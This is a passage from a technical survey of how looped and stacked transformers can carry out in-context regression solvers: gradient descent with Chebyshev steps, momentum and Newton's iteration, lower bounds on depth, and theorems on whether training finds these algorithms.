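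Choosing $A$ more carefully does not help on these prompts. If $a$ is an eigenvalue of $A$, each loop multiplies some part of the error by $1-sa$. No value of $a$ makes this factor smaller than $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ in absolute value at both ends of the range. So a single restricted layer with tied weights needs on the order of $\kappa$ loops in the worst case.

### Chebyshev steps, which differ from layer to layer

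A stack whose layers each have their own step size can do better. After $L$ layers, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has been multiplied by

$$p(\lambda)=(1-\eta_1\lambda)(1-\eta_2\lambda)\cdots(1-\eta_L\lambda)$$

This is a polynomial of degree $L$ that equals 1 at $\lambda=0$ and has its roots at $1/\eta_1,\ldots,1/\eta_L$. The step sizes should keep it small over the whole range of eigenvalues. Equal step sizes put all the roots at one point, so $p$ is tiny near that point but large at the ends of the range. Chebyshev polynomials give the best root positions, which are spread over the range so that $p$ swings between highs and lows of equal size.

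For the illustration's range of 0.5 to 2, the two best step sizes are about 1.39 and 0.56, which together leave 22% of the error at both ends of the range. Two loops with the best single step size, 0.8, leave 36%. The long step alone enlarges the error in the steep direction, multiplying it by −1.78, and the short step then brings it down to 0.22 of its original size. A looped block that repeated the long step would diverge.

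Gatmiry and colleagues use these step sizes to build a restricted-attention stack that needs only order $\sqrt\kappa\,\ln(1/\epsilon)$ layers. Plain weight tying loses this advantage because a one-layer block has only one step size. They note this gap between the looped model and the stack in their results.

Looping a block of several layers, each with its own step size, recovers part of the speed lost by looping a single layer. Suppose $\kappa=100$ and the error has to fall to a thousandth of its initial value in every direction. A single layer with the best step size needs 346 loops, and a stack with Chebyshev step sizes needs 38 layers. With a block of ten layers and the ten best step sizes, each loop reduces the error to 26% of its previous value, so six loops are enough. Those six loops apply 60 layers in total but need weights for only ten.

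### Momentum carried in the state

Another way to close the gap is to give the block a memory of its last move. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a vector $m_t$ and adds a fixed fraction $\mu$ of it to the next step:

$$m_{t+1}=\mu m_t+\frac{\eta}{n}X(y-X^\top w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+m_{t+1}$$

Both coefficients stay the same throughout, so nothing prevents a looped block from using them. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error $e_t$ follows

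$$e_{t+1}=(1+\mu-\eta\lambda)\,e_t-\mu\,e_{t-1}$$

Solutions of this recursion are built from powers $z^t$, where $z^2-(1+\mu-\eta\lambda)z+\mu=0$. The two roots multiply to $\mu$. When they are complex they have equal size, so both have size $\sqrt\mu$ whatever $\lambda$ is. The following choice puts the whole range in this regime, with the two ends exactly on its boundary:

$$\sqrt\mu=\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1},\qquad \eta=\frac{4}{(\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}+\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})^2}$$

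The error then shrinks by a factor close to $\sqrt\mu$ per loop, apart from a term that grows only linearly with the number of loops. For $\kappa=100$ that factor is 0.82, compared with 0.98 for plain gradient descent. So momentum reduces the number of loops needed to order $\sqrt\kappa$, even with tied weights.

Storing $m_t$ takes one extra number per position. A second row can represent $m_t$ by its effect on each input, just as the label row represents $w_t$. Attention supplies the gradient part of the update, and a feed-forward layer can multiply the second row's old entry by $\mu$ and add the new move to the label row. Pure restricted attention has nowhere to store the last move, so it cannot carry out this update.

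Dutta and Sra (2024), in *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers*, built a very similar mechanism for stacked layers. Each layer adds a fraction of the previous layer's memory register to the current attention output, then updates its input by a multiple of the result. They let both coefficients vary by layer and did not study looping, but with constant coefficients their update is the same as the one above.

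Dutta and Sra also claim that the register can run conjugate gradient descent, which solves a $d$-dimensional problem exactly in at most $d$ steps. However, conjugate gradient computes its coefficients from each prompt's gradients, while the network's coefficients are fixed after training. They acknowledge this difference and call the trained version "CGD-like". In their experiments with five-dimensional inputs and four layers, it was competitive with conjugate gradient run separately on each prompt. Good average coefficients seem to work well when all the prompts come from one distribution.

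### Changing the inputs as well as the labels

The layers described so far don't change the inputs, so the match scores stay the same. Ahn and colleagues also studied layers in which $P$ has a nonzero block $B$ in its upper left corner. These layers subtract a multiple of $Sx_j$ from every input $x_j$, including the query, which shrinks the inputs more along steep directions than along flat ones. With a multiple of 0.2, one pass changes the illustration's eigenvalues from 0.5 and 2 to 0.405 and 0.72, lowering $\kappa$ from 4 to 1.8. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found this behaviour in trained models and named it GD++.

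GD++ does not fit well into a loop. With the same $B$ on every pass, the inputs keep shrinking, so the same $A$ changes the residuals less each time. In the three-layer models that Ahn and colleagues trained, $A$ grew from layer to layer, and a block with tied weights cannot reproduce this growth.

Newton's iteration avoids this problem by keeping the original inputs next to the transformed ones. Its update of the estimated inverse expands to $M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$.

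Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, showed how one transformer layer can do this. Each position stores $x_j$ together with $u_j=M_kx_j$, so the full matrix $M_k$ never has to fit in one place. The awkward term in the update is then a sum over positions:

$$M_kSM_kx_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,(x_i^\top u_j)$$

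This has the form of linear attention, with $x_i$ as the key, $u_j$ as the query and $u_i$ as the value. Fu and colleagues use ReLU attention instead, which discards negative scores, so they need two heads to recover both signs. The attention step computes $M_k-\frac12M_kSM_k$, and the feed-forward layer doubles the result.

Fu and colleagues' network has $k+8$ layers for $k$ Newton updates. The first three layers compute the initial estimate, a multiple of $S$, and the last five combine the result with the labels and the query. (They set the multiplier to $2/\lambda_{\max}^2$, at which the estimate never converges along the steepest direction. Any smaller positive value works.) Gatmiry and colleagues observe that the middle layers all have the same weights, so one can loop a single layer and keep the other eight outside the loop.

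Fu and colleagues' network doesn't use the labels until the loops are over, so a linear readout after each loop, like the one in Yang and colleagues' model, could not produce a prediction. If the query's position also stores $M_kx_q$, one linear attention layer can replace the five final layers and compute the prediction as $\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top M_kx_q)$.

Other constructions need more layers per update. Fu and colleagues count thirteen layers for the hand-built looped machine from 2023. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to two linear attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

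### Newton against gradient descent

In symbols, Newton's squaring of the error is

$$I-SM_{k+1}=(I-SM_k)^2$$

If the iteration starts from $M_0=\eta I$, then $I-SM_k=(I-\eta S)^{2^k}$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the initial error by $(I-\eta S)^t$ after $t$ steps. So $k$ Newton updates give exactly the same prediction as $2^k$ steps of gradient descent.

In the illustration, starting from $M_0=0.5I$, both methods first predict 1.25 and then 1.4375. Newton's next three predictions are 1.684, 1.900 and 1.990, while gradient descent gives 1.578, 1.684 and 1.763. Newton follows the same sequence as gradient descent here but skips some of its steps. A single intermediate prediction could therefore come from either method, so telling them apart requires comparing the spacing of several predictions.

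The table shows how many steps each method needs to reduce the error to a thousandth in every direction. The counts assume exact arithmetic and the best constants for the range of eigenvalues. Newton's method starts from a multiple of the identity, and its count excludes the layers that initialize it and read out the result.

| $\kappa$ | Gradient descent, one step size | Momentum | Chebyshev | Newton |
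| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 346 | 58 | 38 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 708 | 381 | 16 |
| Works with one tied layer? | Yes | Yes, with an extra row | No | Yes, with a wider state |

The number of Newton updates needed grows with $\log\kappa$. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$, which squares the effective condition number and so adds several updates, but the growth is still logarithmic.

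### Lower bounds on depth

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that no choice of weights could beat these counts by much. They multiply all the inputs and labels in a prompt by a number $\gamma$ but keep the true weights and the query fixed, so the right answer does not change. The network's prediction is a polynomial in $\gamma$ that equals zero at $\gamma=0$. For the network to be accurate on every prompt in the range, this polynomial has to rise from zero and then stay almost flat over a long interval.

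An argument with Chebyshev polynomials shows that a polynomial needs a degree of at least order $\sqrt\kappa$ to do that. In restricted attention, the keys and queries come from the unchanged inputs, so each layer adds at most 2 to the degree. The network therefore needs order $\sqrt\kappa$ layers. With fewer, the prediction for some prompt in the range misses the right answer by at least a fixed fraction. At $\kappa=100$, for example, even the best ten step sizes leave 26% of the error at some eigenvalue.

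In unrestricted attention, the queries, keys and values may all come from the changing state, so their product can triple the degree. After $L$ layers the degree can reach $3^L$, so order $\log\kappa$ layers are necessary, and Fu and colleagues' network shows that this many are also enough. Chebyshev steps likewise match the restricted bound. Momentum needs the same order of layers as Chebyshev steps, because storing the previous update does not let a layer raise the degree any faster.

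The bounds cover attention with linear or ReLU scores but not softmax, because the proof needs the scores to grow in proportion to the inputs. They are also worst-case results, and a network can have a low average error while failing on rare prompts at the edge of the range.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested how depth affects restricted linear attention, using ten-dimensional inputs and twenty examples per prompt. The covariance was $sI$, with $s$ drawn uniformly from 1 to $\kappa$, for $\kappa$ of 2, 4 and 8. A wider range needed more layers or loops, as the theory predicts. A looped model with $L$ loops came close to a stack of $L$ layers even at $\kappa=8$. This is weak evidence about the gap between order $\kappa$ and order $\sqrt\kappa$, since 8 and $\sqrt8$ differ by a factor of less than three. A run at $\kappa=100$ would be a better test if training the stack finds unequal step sizes.

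### When extra loops help

The lower bounds concern a block that has to handle many different covariances. If all the prompts share one covariance $\Sigma$ and contain many examples, $S$ is always close to $\Sigma$, so the block can use $A=\Sigma^{-1}$ and finish in one pass. In the illustration, $A$ with diagonal entries 2 and 0.5 gives the answer 2 in one pass. But on a prompt with inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), where the steep and flat directions are swapped, the same $A$ multiplies the error in the first coordinate by −3 on every loop.

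*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives when extra loops reduce the average error of a looped linear-attention model. If the inputs are isotropic or share one fixed covariance, extra loops help only when the number of examples is limited relative to the dimension. As the ratio of examples to dimension grows without bound, one loop does as well as any number. If the covariance instead rotates at random from prompt to prompt, no fixed preconditioner suits every prompt, so training leads to a multiple of the identity, which is plain gradient descent. More loops then help however long the prompt is. If the covariance eigenvalues and the true weights follow power laws, the loss also falls as a power of the number of loops.

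Prompts like those of Garg and colleagues draw their inputs from an isotropic distribution but contain only 40 examples in 20 dimensions. In the large-dimension limit with the same ratio $n/d$ of examples to dimensions and no noise, Bordelon and colleagues' loss formula gives a third of the initial squared error after the best single loop and 19% after the best two. (For one loop they print $(1+n/d)^{-2}$, which would be a ninth, but minimising their formula gives $1/(1+n/d)$.) Further loops help here because so few inputs are spread unevenly, even though their distribution is isotropic.

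Bordelon and colleagues also untied the layers in the rotating, noise-free case. The loss depends on the layers' step sizes but not on their order, so layers that start with equal step sizes receive equal updates and stay equal throughout training. The untied model then trains exactly like the looped one. It can represent Chebyshev's unequal steps, but idealised gradient training from equal step sizes never reaches them.

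## When does training provably find such an algorithm?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and Bordelon and colleagues' result on Chebyshev steps shows that it sometimes doesn't. A proof that training finds a solver must also show that the solver's weights, or weights close to them, have the lowest training loss, and that gradient descent from a given start reaches them instead of stopping at weights with higher loss.

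Ahn and colleagues found the minimum of the training loss for a single linear attention layer. For deeper stacks, they showed only that the model carries out gradient descent at some stationary points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Gatmiry and colleagues, in the paper with the looped construction, characterised the minimum for any number of loops and proved that training approaches it. However, their results guarantee almost nothing for prompts of realistic length.

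### The minimum of the training loss

Each training prompt has $n$ inputs from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, where $n>d$. The true weights $w^*$ come from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the labels have no noise. With this choice, a network that always answers zero has an expected squared error of $d$, whatever $\Sigma$ is. The attention layer is the restricted one from the construction with one addition, a vector $u$:

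$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}A&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\u^\top&1\end{bmatrix}$$

If $u$ is nonzero, each position sends a fixed combination of its input coordinates along with its label entry. Training can change only $A$ and $u$. The loss $\ell(A,u)$ is the squared error after the last of $L$ loops, averaged over all possible prompts.

The theorem requires enough examples per prompt:

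$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\le 2^{-2L}$$

Every global minimum of the loss then has $u=0$ and

$$(1-c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\preceq A\preceq(1+c)\,\Sigma^{-1},\qquad c=8\left(\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\right)^{1/(2L)}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means the inequality holds in every direction. The minimum loss is at most $8Ld^2\,2^{2L}/\sqrt n$. Since $u=0$, the best block is the one in the construction, so it runs $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Its preconditioner is close to the inverse covariance if $c$ is small.

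Setting the vector $u$ to zero never raises the loss, because its contribution to the prediction depends only on the inputs. For given inputs, $w^*$ and $-w^*$ are equally likely, so this contribution is uncorrelated with the rest of the error. It therefore adds only its own mean square to the average loss, which cannot be negative.

With $u=0$, Gatmiry and colleagues write the loss as

$$\ell(A)=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}\left[(I-A^{1/2}SA^{1/2})^{2L}\right]$$

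where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the examples in one prompt. If $S$ always equalled $\Sigma$, the loss would be zero at $A=\Sigma^{-1}$. In a real prompt $S$ fluctuates around $\Sigma$, so the proof has to bound the effect of the fluctuations on high powers of $S$. For this it uses Isserlis' theorem, which turns the average of a product of Gaussian variables into a sum over all ways of pairing them up.

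### Why training does not get stuck

The convergence theorem adds two assumptions: the inputs are isotropic ($\Sigma=I$), and $u$ starts at zero. The loss is quadratic in $u$ and lowest at $u=0$, so $u$ then stays there and only $A$ moves. It follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{dA}{d\tau}=-\nabla\ell(A)$$

The proof rests on an inequality known as gradient dominance:

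$$\|\nabla\ell(A)\|^2\ \ge\ \frac1{16}\,\ell(A)^{(2L-1)/L}$$

The exponent is easiest to understand in one dimension with unlimited examples, where $S=1$ and the loss is $\ell=(1-a)^{2L}$. Its slope is $-2L(1-a)^{2L-1}$, and its squared slope is $4L^2\,\ell^{(2L-1)/L}$. In more dimensions, the proof applies the same comparison of powers to the eigenvalues of $A$. This works as long as the loss is large compared with the sampling noise in $S$, so the inequality holds only above a certain loss.

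Above that level, no point can have a zero gradient, so the flow cannot stop at a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The inequality also gives a speed. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient, so

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\tau}\le-\frac1{16}\,\ell^{(2L-1)/L}$$

With one loop the exponent is 1, and the loss falls exponentially. With $L>1$ loops, the time to reduce the loss to $\xi$ grows like $\xi^{-(L-1)/L}$, which is $1/\sqrt\xi$ for two loops and nearly $1/\xi$ for many. Training slows because extra loops flatten the loss near its minimum. At $a=0.9$ in the one-dimensional case, the loss is $0.01$ with one loop but $10^{-10}$ with five, so almost no gradient remains to correct $a$.

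Gatmiry and colleagues observed this slowdown in experiments with ten-dimensional isotropic inputs, where $A$ converged to the identity more slowly when the model had more loops. A model with a single loop did not converge in the same setup, and they did not explain why.

### How many examples the theorems need

Take the smallest interesting case, two dimensions and two loops. The condition becomes $64/\sqrt n\le1/16$, so each prompt needs at least $1{,}048{,}576$ examples.

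Even then, the bound on $A$ is too loose to be useful. At the smallest $n$ that the condition permits, $c$ equals 4 for every $d$ and $L$, so $A$ may lie anywhere between $-3\Sigma^{-1}$ and $5\Sigma^{-1}$. This range includes $A=0$, where the block does nothing, and $A=5\Sigma^{-1}$, where each loop multiplies the error by about $-4$. The bound on the loss is more informative, because it shows that the minimum loss is at most 1, while $A=0$ has a loss of 2.

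$c$ falls below 1 only when $\sqrt n$ exceeds $64\cdot8^4=262{,}144$, which requires about $6.9\times10^{10}$ examples. The proof contains a tighter inequality, with a factor of 4 where the theorem has 8, that would reduce this number to $2.7\times10^8$.

The convergence theorem needs even more examples. It guarantees that the loss falls below $\xi$ only for $\xi\ge16Ld\,16^L/\sqrt n$. (The main text states the gradient-dominance inequality with $4^L$ in this threshold, but the proof in the appendix gives $16^L$.) With a million examples, the lowest loss the theorem can guarantee is 16, eight times the loss of a block that does nothing.

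| Guarantee for $d=2$, $L=2$ | Examples per prompt |
| --- | --- |
| The theorem on the minimum applies | $1.0\times10^6$ |
| Training reaches a lower loss than $A=0$ | $6.7\times10^7$ |
| The bound on the best $A$ excludes $A=0$ | $6.9\times10^{10}$ |
| The bound on the trained $A$ excludes $A=0$ | $5\times10^{21}$ |

These numbers grow exponentially with the number of loops. Each extra loop multiplies the first by more than 16 and the third by more than 4,096. For Yang and colleagues' linear task, with 20 dimensions and 20 loops, the theorem on the minimum would require about $5\times10^{33}$ examples per prompt, whereas their prompts had 40.

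The bound on the loss also gets worse as $L$ increases, although extra steps of gradient descent should reduce the error. This is because the proof expands $(I-A^{1/2}SA^{1/2})^{2L}$ and bounds each term separately. The terms alternate in sign and mostly cancel, but their error bounds add up, which produces the factor $2^{2L}$.

### Where the minimum really is

We can calculate the true minimum in small cases. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, give the exact answer for one layer and isotropic inputs, in a version of the task where the network outputs the weight vector. The best layer takes one plain gradient step of size

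$$\eta^*=\frac{n}{n+d+1}$$

With two dimensions and 40 examples, this is 0.93, about 7% below the ideal value of 1. For two loops, the known moments of random covariance matrices give a best step size of about 0.91 and a loss of 0.023, about 1% of the loss at $A=0$. So with 40 examples, $A$ is closer to the inverse covariance than the theorem can guarantee with 70 billion.

Gatmiry and colleagues call their estimate "essentially the best that one can hope for" because even the one-layer minimum is not exactly $\Sigma^{-1}$. That is a fair reason not to expect $c=0$, but it does not justify the rate. In these two cases, the distance between the best $A$ and the ideal shrinks like $1/n$ for large $n$, while their bound shrinks like $n^{-1/(4L)}$.

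For isotropic inputs, a short argument suggests that the exponential demand comes from the proof technique and not from the problem. Gatmiry and colleagues call the loss highly non-convex in $A$. But $A^{1/2}SA^{1/2}$ and $S^{1/2}AS^{1/2}$ have the same eigenvalues, so for symmetric, positive semidefinite $A$ their formula can also be written as

$$\ell(A)=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}\left[(I-S^{1/2}AS^{1/2})^{2L}\right]$$

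The matrix inside the brackets is a constant plus a linear function of $A$, and the trace of an even power of a symmetric matrix is convex, so the loss is convex in $A$. Rotating $A$ does not change the loss, because the inputs have no preferred direction. Averaging $A$ over all rotations therefore cannot raise the loss, and it produces a multiple of the identity. So for any number of examples or loops, the minimum is at $A=aI$ for some number $a$.

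(Strictly, the formula for the loss treats $(I-SA)^L$ as a symmetric matrix, which is correct when $A=aI$. For other symmetric $A$ the true loss is at least as large, so the minimum stays where it is.)

The same symmetry simplifies training. If $A$ starts at zero, the gradient is always a multiple of the identity, so training only has to find the number $a$, and the loss is convex in $a$. This result holds for prompts of any length but, unlike a general convergence theorem, doesn't cover training from an arbitrary starting matrix.

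Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. With five-dimensional inputs, the trained $A$ came very close to the identity even when prompts had fewer examples than dimensions, and they list a proof of this as an open question. The argument above explains the shape of $A$ but not a size near 1. With three examples in five dimensions, the best multiple of the identity is 0.33 for one loop and about 0.30 for two, so the match with fewer examples than dimensions can only hold up to an overall scale.

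### Weakening the demand for examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* that a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough for a looped linear transformer if the inputs are well conditioned. They criticise the requirement that the number of examples grow exponentially with the number of loops.

Their task reverses the usual one. The prompt contains examples with labels $y_i=x_i^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ has length 1, and then a target number $\alpha$. The network has to output a vector $v$ whose product with $\theta^*$ is $\alpha$. One such vector is $\alpha\theta^*$, so the network can solve the task by estimating $\theta^*$. The last position in the prompt stores the current estimate, up to a sign, and each loop changes it by

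$$v_{t+1}=v_t-\eta\,X(X^\top v_t-\alpha y)$$

This is gradient descent on a regression with labels $\alpha y_i$. It keeps the weight vector in the state, unlike the construction with residuals. After $L$ loops, the error is at most $|\alpha|\,e^{-L/(2\kappa)}$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the examples in the prompt.

The bound depends on $n$ only through $\kappa$, which stays bounded for Gaussian inputs if $n$ is a large enough multiple of $d$. With twice as many examples as dimensions, $\kappa$ is about 34, and the bound guarantees an error of 1% after 313 loops. With ten times as many, $\kappa$ is about 3.7, and 35 loops are enough.

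Chen and colleagues' theorem does not replace the one they criticise, because it does not show that their weights minimise a training loss or that training reaches them. They set the attention matrices by hand, using the identity for the combined key and query matrix, so their result covers expressivity and gives an error bound for a given prompt. Gradient descent works without exponentially many examples. That number arose when Gatmiry and colleagues tried to locate the minimum of the average loss, which Chen and colleagues do not attempt. Chen and colleagues' step size also has to suit the largest eigenvalue of the prompt's covariance, so whether a block with a fixed step size works still depends on the kind of prompts it receives.

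Huang and colleagues prove that training converges, but for a model that loops differently. They mainly study chain of thought, in which a network generates intermediate results and takes them as input before it answers. Their model is one linear attention layer that takes the examples and the current weight estimate $w_t$ as input, appends the next estimate to the sequence, and then runs again on the longer sequence. Each example's match score can equal its current error $x_i^\top w_t-y_i$, and its value can be a multiple of $x_i$, so the weighted sum is the gradient.

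Without the intermediate results, the best such layer takes the single step of size $\eta^*$. The remaining squared error is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the original, again about a third for 40 examples in 20 dimensions. Reducing it to 1% would take about 100 examples per dimension. With chain of thought, the same layer can take many steps and recover the regression weights almost exactly. Huang and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that gradient flow finds layer parameters that do this.

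But the training signal is much stronger than in a looped transformer, because the network is given the correct sequence of gradient descent iterates and has to predict each one from those before it. That theorem shows that a layer can learn gradient descent when its training data include each step.

Huang and colleagues also apply their technique to looped transformers and report that looping significantly improves final performance on in-context regression. This claim is about the error a looped model can reach. Their convergence theorem for chain of thought does not by itself extend to training through the loops.

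### Logistic regression with softmax attention

The regression theorems all use linear attention, but Zhang and Cao (2026) analyse softmax attention on a classification task in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. Each label is the sign of $x_i^\top\theta^*$ (1 or −1), so the examples determine at most the direction of $\theta^*$. The network has to output an estimate of this direction.

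Let $z_i=y_ix_i$. An estimate $\theta$ classifies example $i$ correctly if $\theta^\top z_i$ is positive. The loss to minimise within the prompt is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$$

(Zhang and Cao follow the convention of calling this logistic regression, although the exponential loss differs slightly from the logistic one.) Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by the loss before taking a step:

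$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)}{\mathcal L(\theta_t)}=\theta_t+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{-\theta_t^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta_t^\top z_j}}\,z_i$$

The fraction on the right is a softmax. If the match scores are $-\theta_t^\top z_i$ and the values are $\alpha z_i$, one single-head attention layer computes the step exactly for any examples.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with label 1, and $\alpha=1$. At $\theta=(0,0)$, both examples get weight 0.5, so the first step gives (0.5, 1). The first example is now closer to being misclassified, so it gets 82% of the weight, and the next estimate is about (1.32, 1.36). The estimate keeps growing, and its direction turns slowly towards (2, 1), the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest $\theta^\top z_i$ as large as possible for a given length of $\theta$. Zhang and Cao use an earlier result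 on normalized gradient descent to show that, after $L$ loops, the distance between the estimate's direction and the maximum-margin direction is of order $\log n/(\alpha L)$.

Their training theorem covers a single layer, which they loop only after training. The layer learns to imitate one step of plain, unnormalized gradient descent from a random unit vector $\theta_0$. Both weight matrices start at zero, the inputs are isotropic Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and $n$ has to be at least of order $d^2$. All entries of the matrices are free to change, but Zhang and Cao prove that only two numbers do. These are $C_1$, which scales the values, and $C_2$, which scales the match scores. Training converges exponentially fast to a point within order $1/d$ of

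$$C_1=\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2},\qquad C_2=1$$

A layer of this form performs normalized gradient descent even though its teacher did not use normalization. Zhang and Cao conclude that transformers may learn algorithms that differ from the one used to supervise them. But the architecture determines most of this result, because any positive $C_1$ and $C_2$ give normalized gradient descent on rescaled inputs. A softmax layer with this structure therefore cannot perform the teacher's algorithm exactly.

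The two algorithms also barely differ on the training data. In high dimensions a random $\theta_0$ is almost orthogonal to $\theta^*$, so the loss $\mathcal L(\theta_0)$ is close to the constant $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The learned $C_1$ multiplies by this constant and cancels the normalization. The difference appears only when the layer runs repeatedly and the loss moves away from its starting value.

In experiments with one layer and 60 to 150 examples in 20 to 30 dimensions, the two numbers came close to the values the theorem predicts, and all other entries stayed near zero. When Zhang and Cao looped the trained layer on prompts with 500 examples, its estimates stayed very close to those of normalized gradient descent at every loop and were better than those of plain gradient descent. They also prove that, for inputs from a broad class of distributions (those with a log-concave density), the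 error in the direction is at most of order $\log n/(\alpha L)+d/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

In another experiment, closer to how people train looped transformers, Zhang and Cao trained the layer through all its loops at once, with 5, 10 or 20 loops, and scored only the final direction against $\theta^*$. Models with more loops learned faster and reached a lower loss. Heatmaps of the 20-loop model's weights show the block structure that the construction requires. This is good evidence that training can find the solver without supervision on its intermediate steps, but Zhang and Cao acknowledge that their theory does not cover this kind of training.

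The match between softmax and normalized gradient descent depends on the exponential loss. For squared error, the gradient weights each example by its residual, and residuals can be negative and don't sum to one. A single softmax head cannot produce such weights, so this theorem does not explain how Yang and colleagues' softmax model fits a linear function.

### The power method for principal components

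*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) proves that training through all the loops converges. The task is to find the leading principal component of a set of vectors $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, which is the eigenvector of $G=XX^\top$ with the largest eigenvalue. The power method starts from a random vector $a$, then repeatedly multiplies it by $G$ and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication enlarges the part of $a$ along the leading eigenvector more than the other parts.

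The looped block is linear attention followed by layer normalization, which here scales the vector at each position to length 1. The loss is the squared distance between the final output and the leading eigenspace. It doesn't involve the power method or the vectors after earlier loops.

At the start of training, the combined key and query matrix $W$ is zero, and the combined value matrix $V$ is zero except for an identity matrix in its lower left block. The input vectors have length 1, and their distribution does not change under rotation. For gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, Wu and colleagues prove that $V$ keeps this pattern, with a number $v$ multiplying the identity. $W$ develops a single nonzero block, equal to $w$ times the identity. One loop then computes

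$$a\leftarrow\frac{(I+\rho G)\,a}{\|(I+\rho G)\,a\|},\qquad\rho=wv$$

The identity matrix in this formula comes from the residual connection. During training, $\rho$ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, so the old vector contributes less and less to the result and the block approaches an exact step of the power method. If the two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 2, each loop multiplies the second component, relative to the first, by 0.6 when $\rho=1$ and by 0.51 when $\rho=10$, compared with 0.5 for the power method.

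The training loss approaches a positive limit, because $L$ steps of the power method don't reach the eigenvector exactly. Its distance from the limit falls like one over the square root of the number of training steps.

The proof relies on symmetry. The data look the same after any rotation, so the gradient for each active block must commute with all rotations, which makes it a multiple of the identity. Wu and colleagues show separately that the remaining blocks receive no gradient. This leaves one number, $\rho$, and the loss decreases as $\rho$ increases.

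Layer normalization is essential. Without it, one loop computes $a+\gamma Ga$ for some $\gamma$, which is never a multiple of $Ga$ for general data. Wu and colleagues trained a single layer to imitate one step of the power method and proved that, without normalization, $\gamma$ converges to a finite value and some error always remains. With normalization, only the direction of the output matters, so a large $\gamma$ can make the $a$ term negligible.

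They describe the main result as an "algorithmic implicit bias", meaning that gradient descent selects the power method from the many methods that can find a principal component. The proof supports the narrower claim that training from the chosen initialization can only reach blocks of the form above, each of which performs the power method on $I+\rho G$. The initialization and the symmetry of the data therefore determine the algorithm, and training only tunes its speed.

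The experiment used 32 vectors in 16 dimensions and ten loops. After training, the only large entries in both matrices were on the diagonals of the two predicted blocks, and $w$ and $v$ grew at about the predicted rate, the fourth root of the number of training steps. Training started from the same special weights as in the theorem, so the experiment tests the theory with finite data and random batches but does not show whether other starting weights would lead to the same algorithm.

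### What the theorems leave out

None of these theorems covers a model with a feed-forward layer, though that layer holds two thirds of the weights in Yang and colleagues' block. Only the work on logistic regression includes softmax, and it covers the training of a single layer.

| Work | What training covers | Attention | Weights that change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gatmiry and colleagues | All $L$ loops, scored on the label | Linear | $A$ only |
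| Chen and colleagues | Nothing; weights set by hand | Linear | None |
| Huang and colleagues (chain of thought) | One layer, shown every gradient step | Linear | Three blocks |
| Zhang and Cao | One layer, shown one gradient step | Softmax | Two numbers |
| Wu and colleagues | All $L$ loops, scored on the component | Linear, with layer normalization | Two numbers |

In the last three rows, the theorems allow every weight to change, but the initialization keeps most of them at zero. This is less restrictive than fixing those weights in advance, but it still excludes the random initialization of ordinary training. The theorems also do not establish whether small disturbances to the zero weights would shrink or grow. The analyses average over all possible prompts, and every convergence proof uses training data without a preferred direction. With such data the best preconditioner is a multiple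 of the identity, so none of the proofs shows that training learns a preconditioner that treats different directions differently. Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem on the minimum allows a general covariance, but it does not show that training reaches that minimum.

Some of these gaps could be explored by experiments that need little compute. For example, training Wu and colleagues' block from random weights would involve only two 32 × 32 matrices. If the same two diagonals emerged, the special initialization would seem only to make the proof easier; otherwise, the learned algorithm would depend on the initialization.

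## Do the iterations of a full trained model match an optimizer's steps?

No theorem covers Yang and colleagues' full trained model, so only measurements can show whether its loops follow an optimizer. The most detailed measurements come from standard transformers, whose successive layers resemble Newton's iteration more than gradient descent. For looped models with softmax attention, the evidence is limited to a probing experiment and some comparisons of average error.

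### What a match would require

Gradient descent, Newton's iteration and the closed form all reach the least squares solution, so a looped model that predicts well at loop 20 could have used any of them. To match a solver's steps, the model should make the same prediction as the solver on the same prompt after every loop, where each loop may correspond to a fixed number of solver steps.

Comparing a model's loops with an optimizer's steps is only informative before the model converges. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that once a looped model has reached a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing and successive loops look alike, whatever the earlier loops did. They trained 64 small looped transformers on two bit-string tasks. Accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 1, yet skipping a loop left every solved example correct in all 50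 models that solved enough examples to test, so the skipping test could not show which models were accurate on longer inputs.

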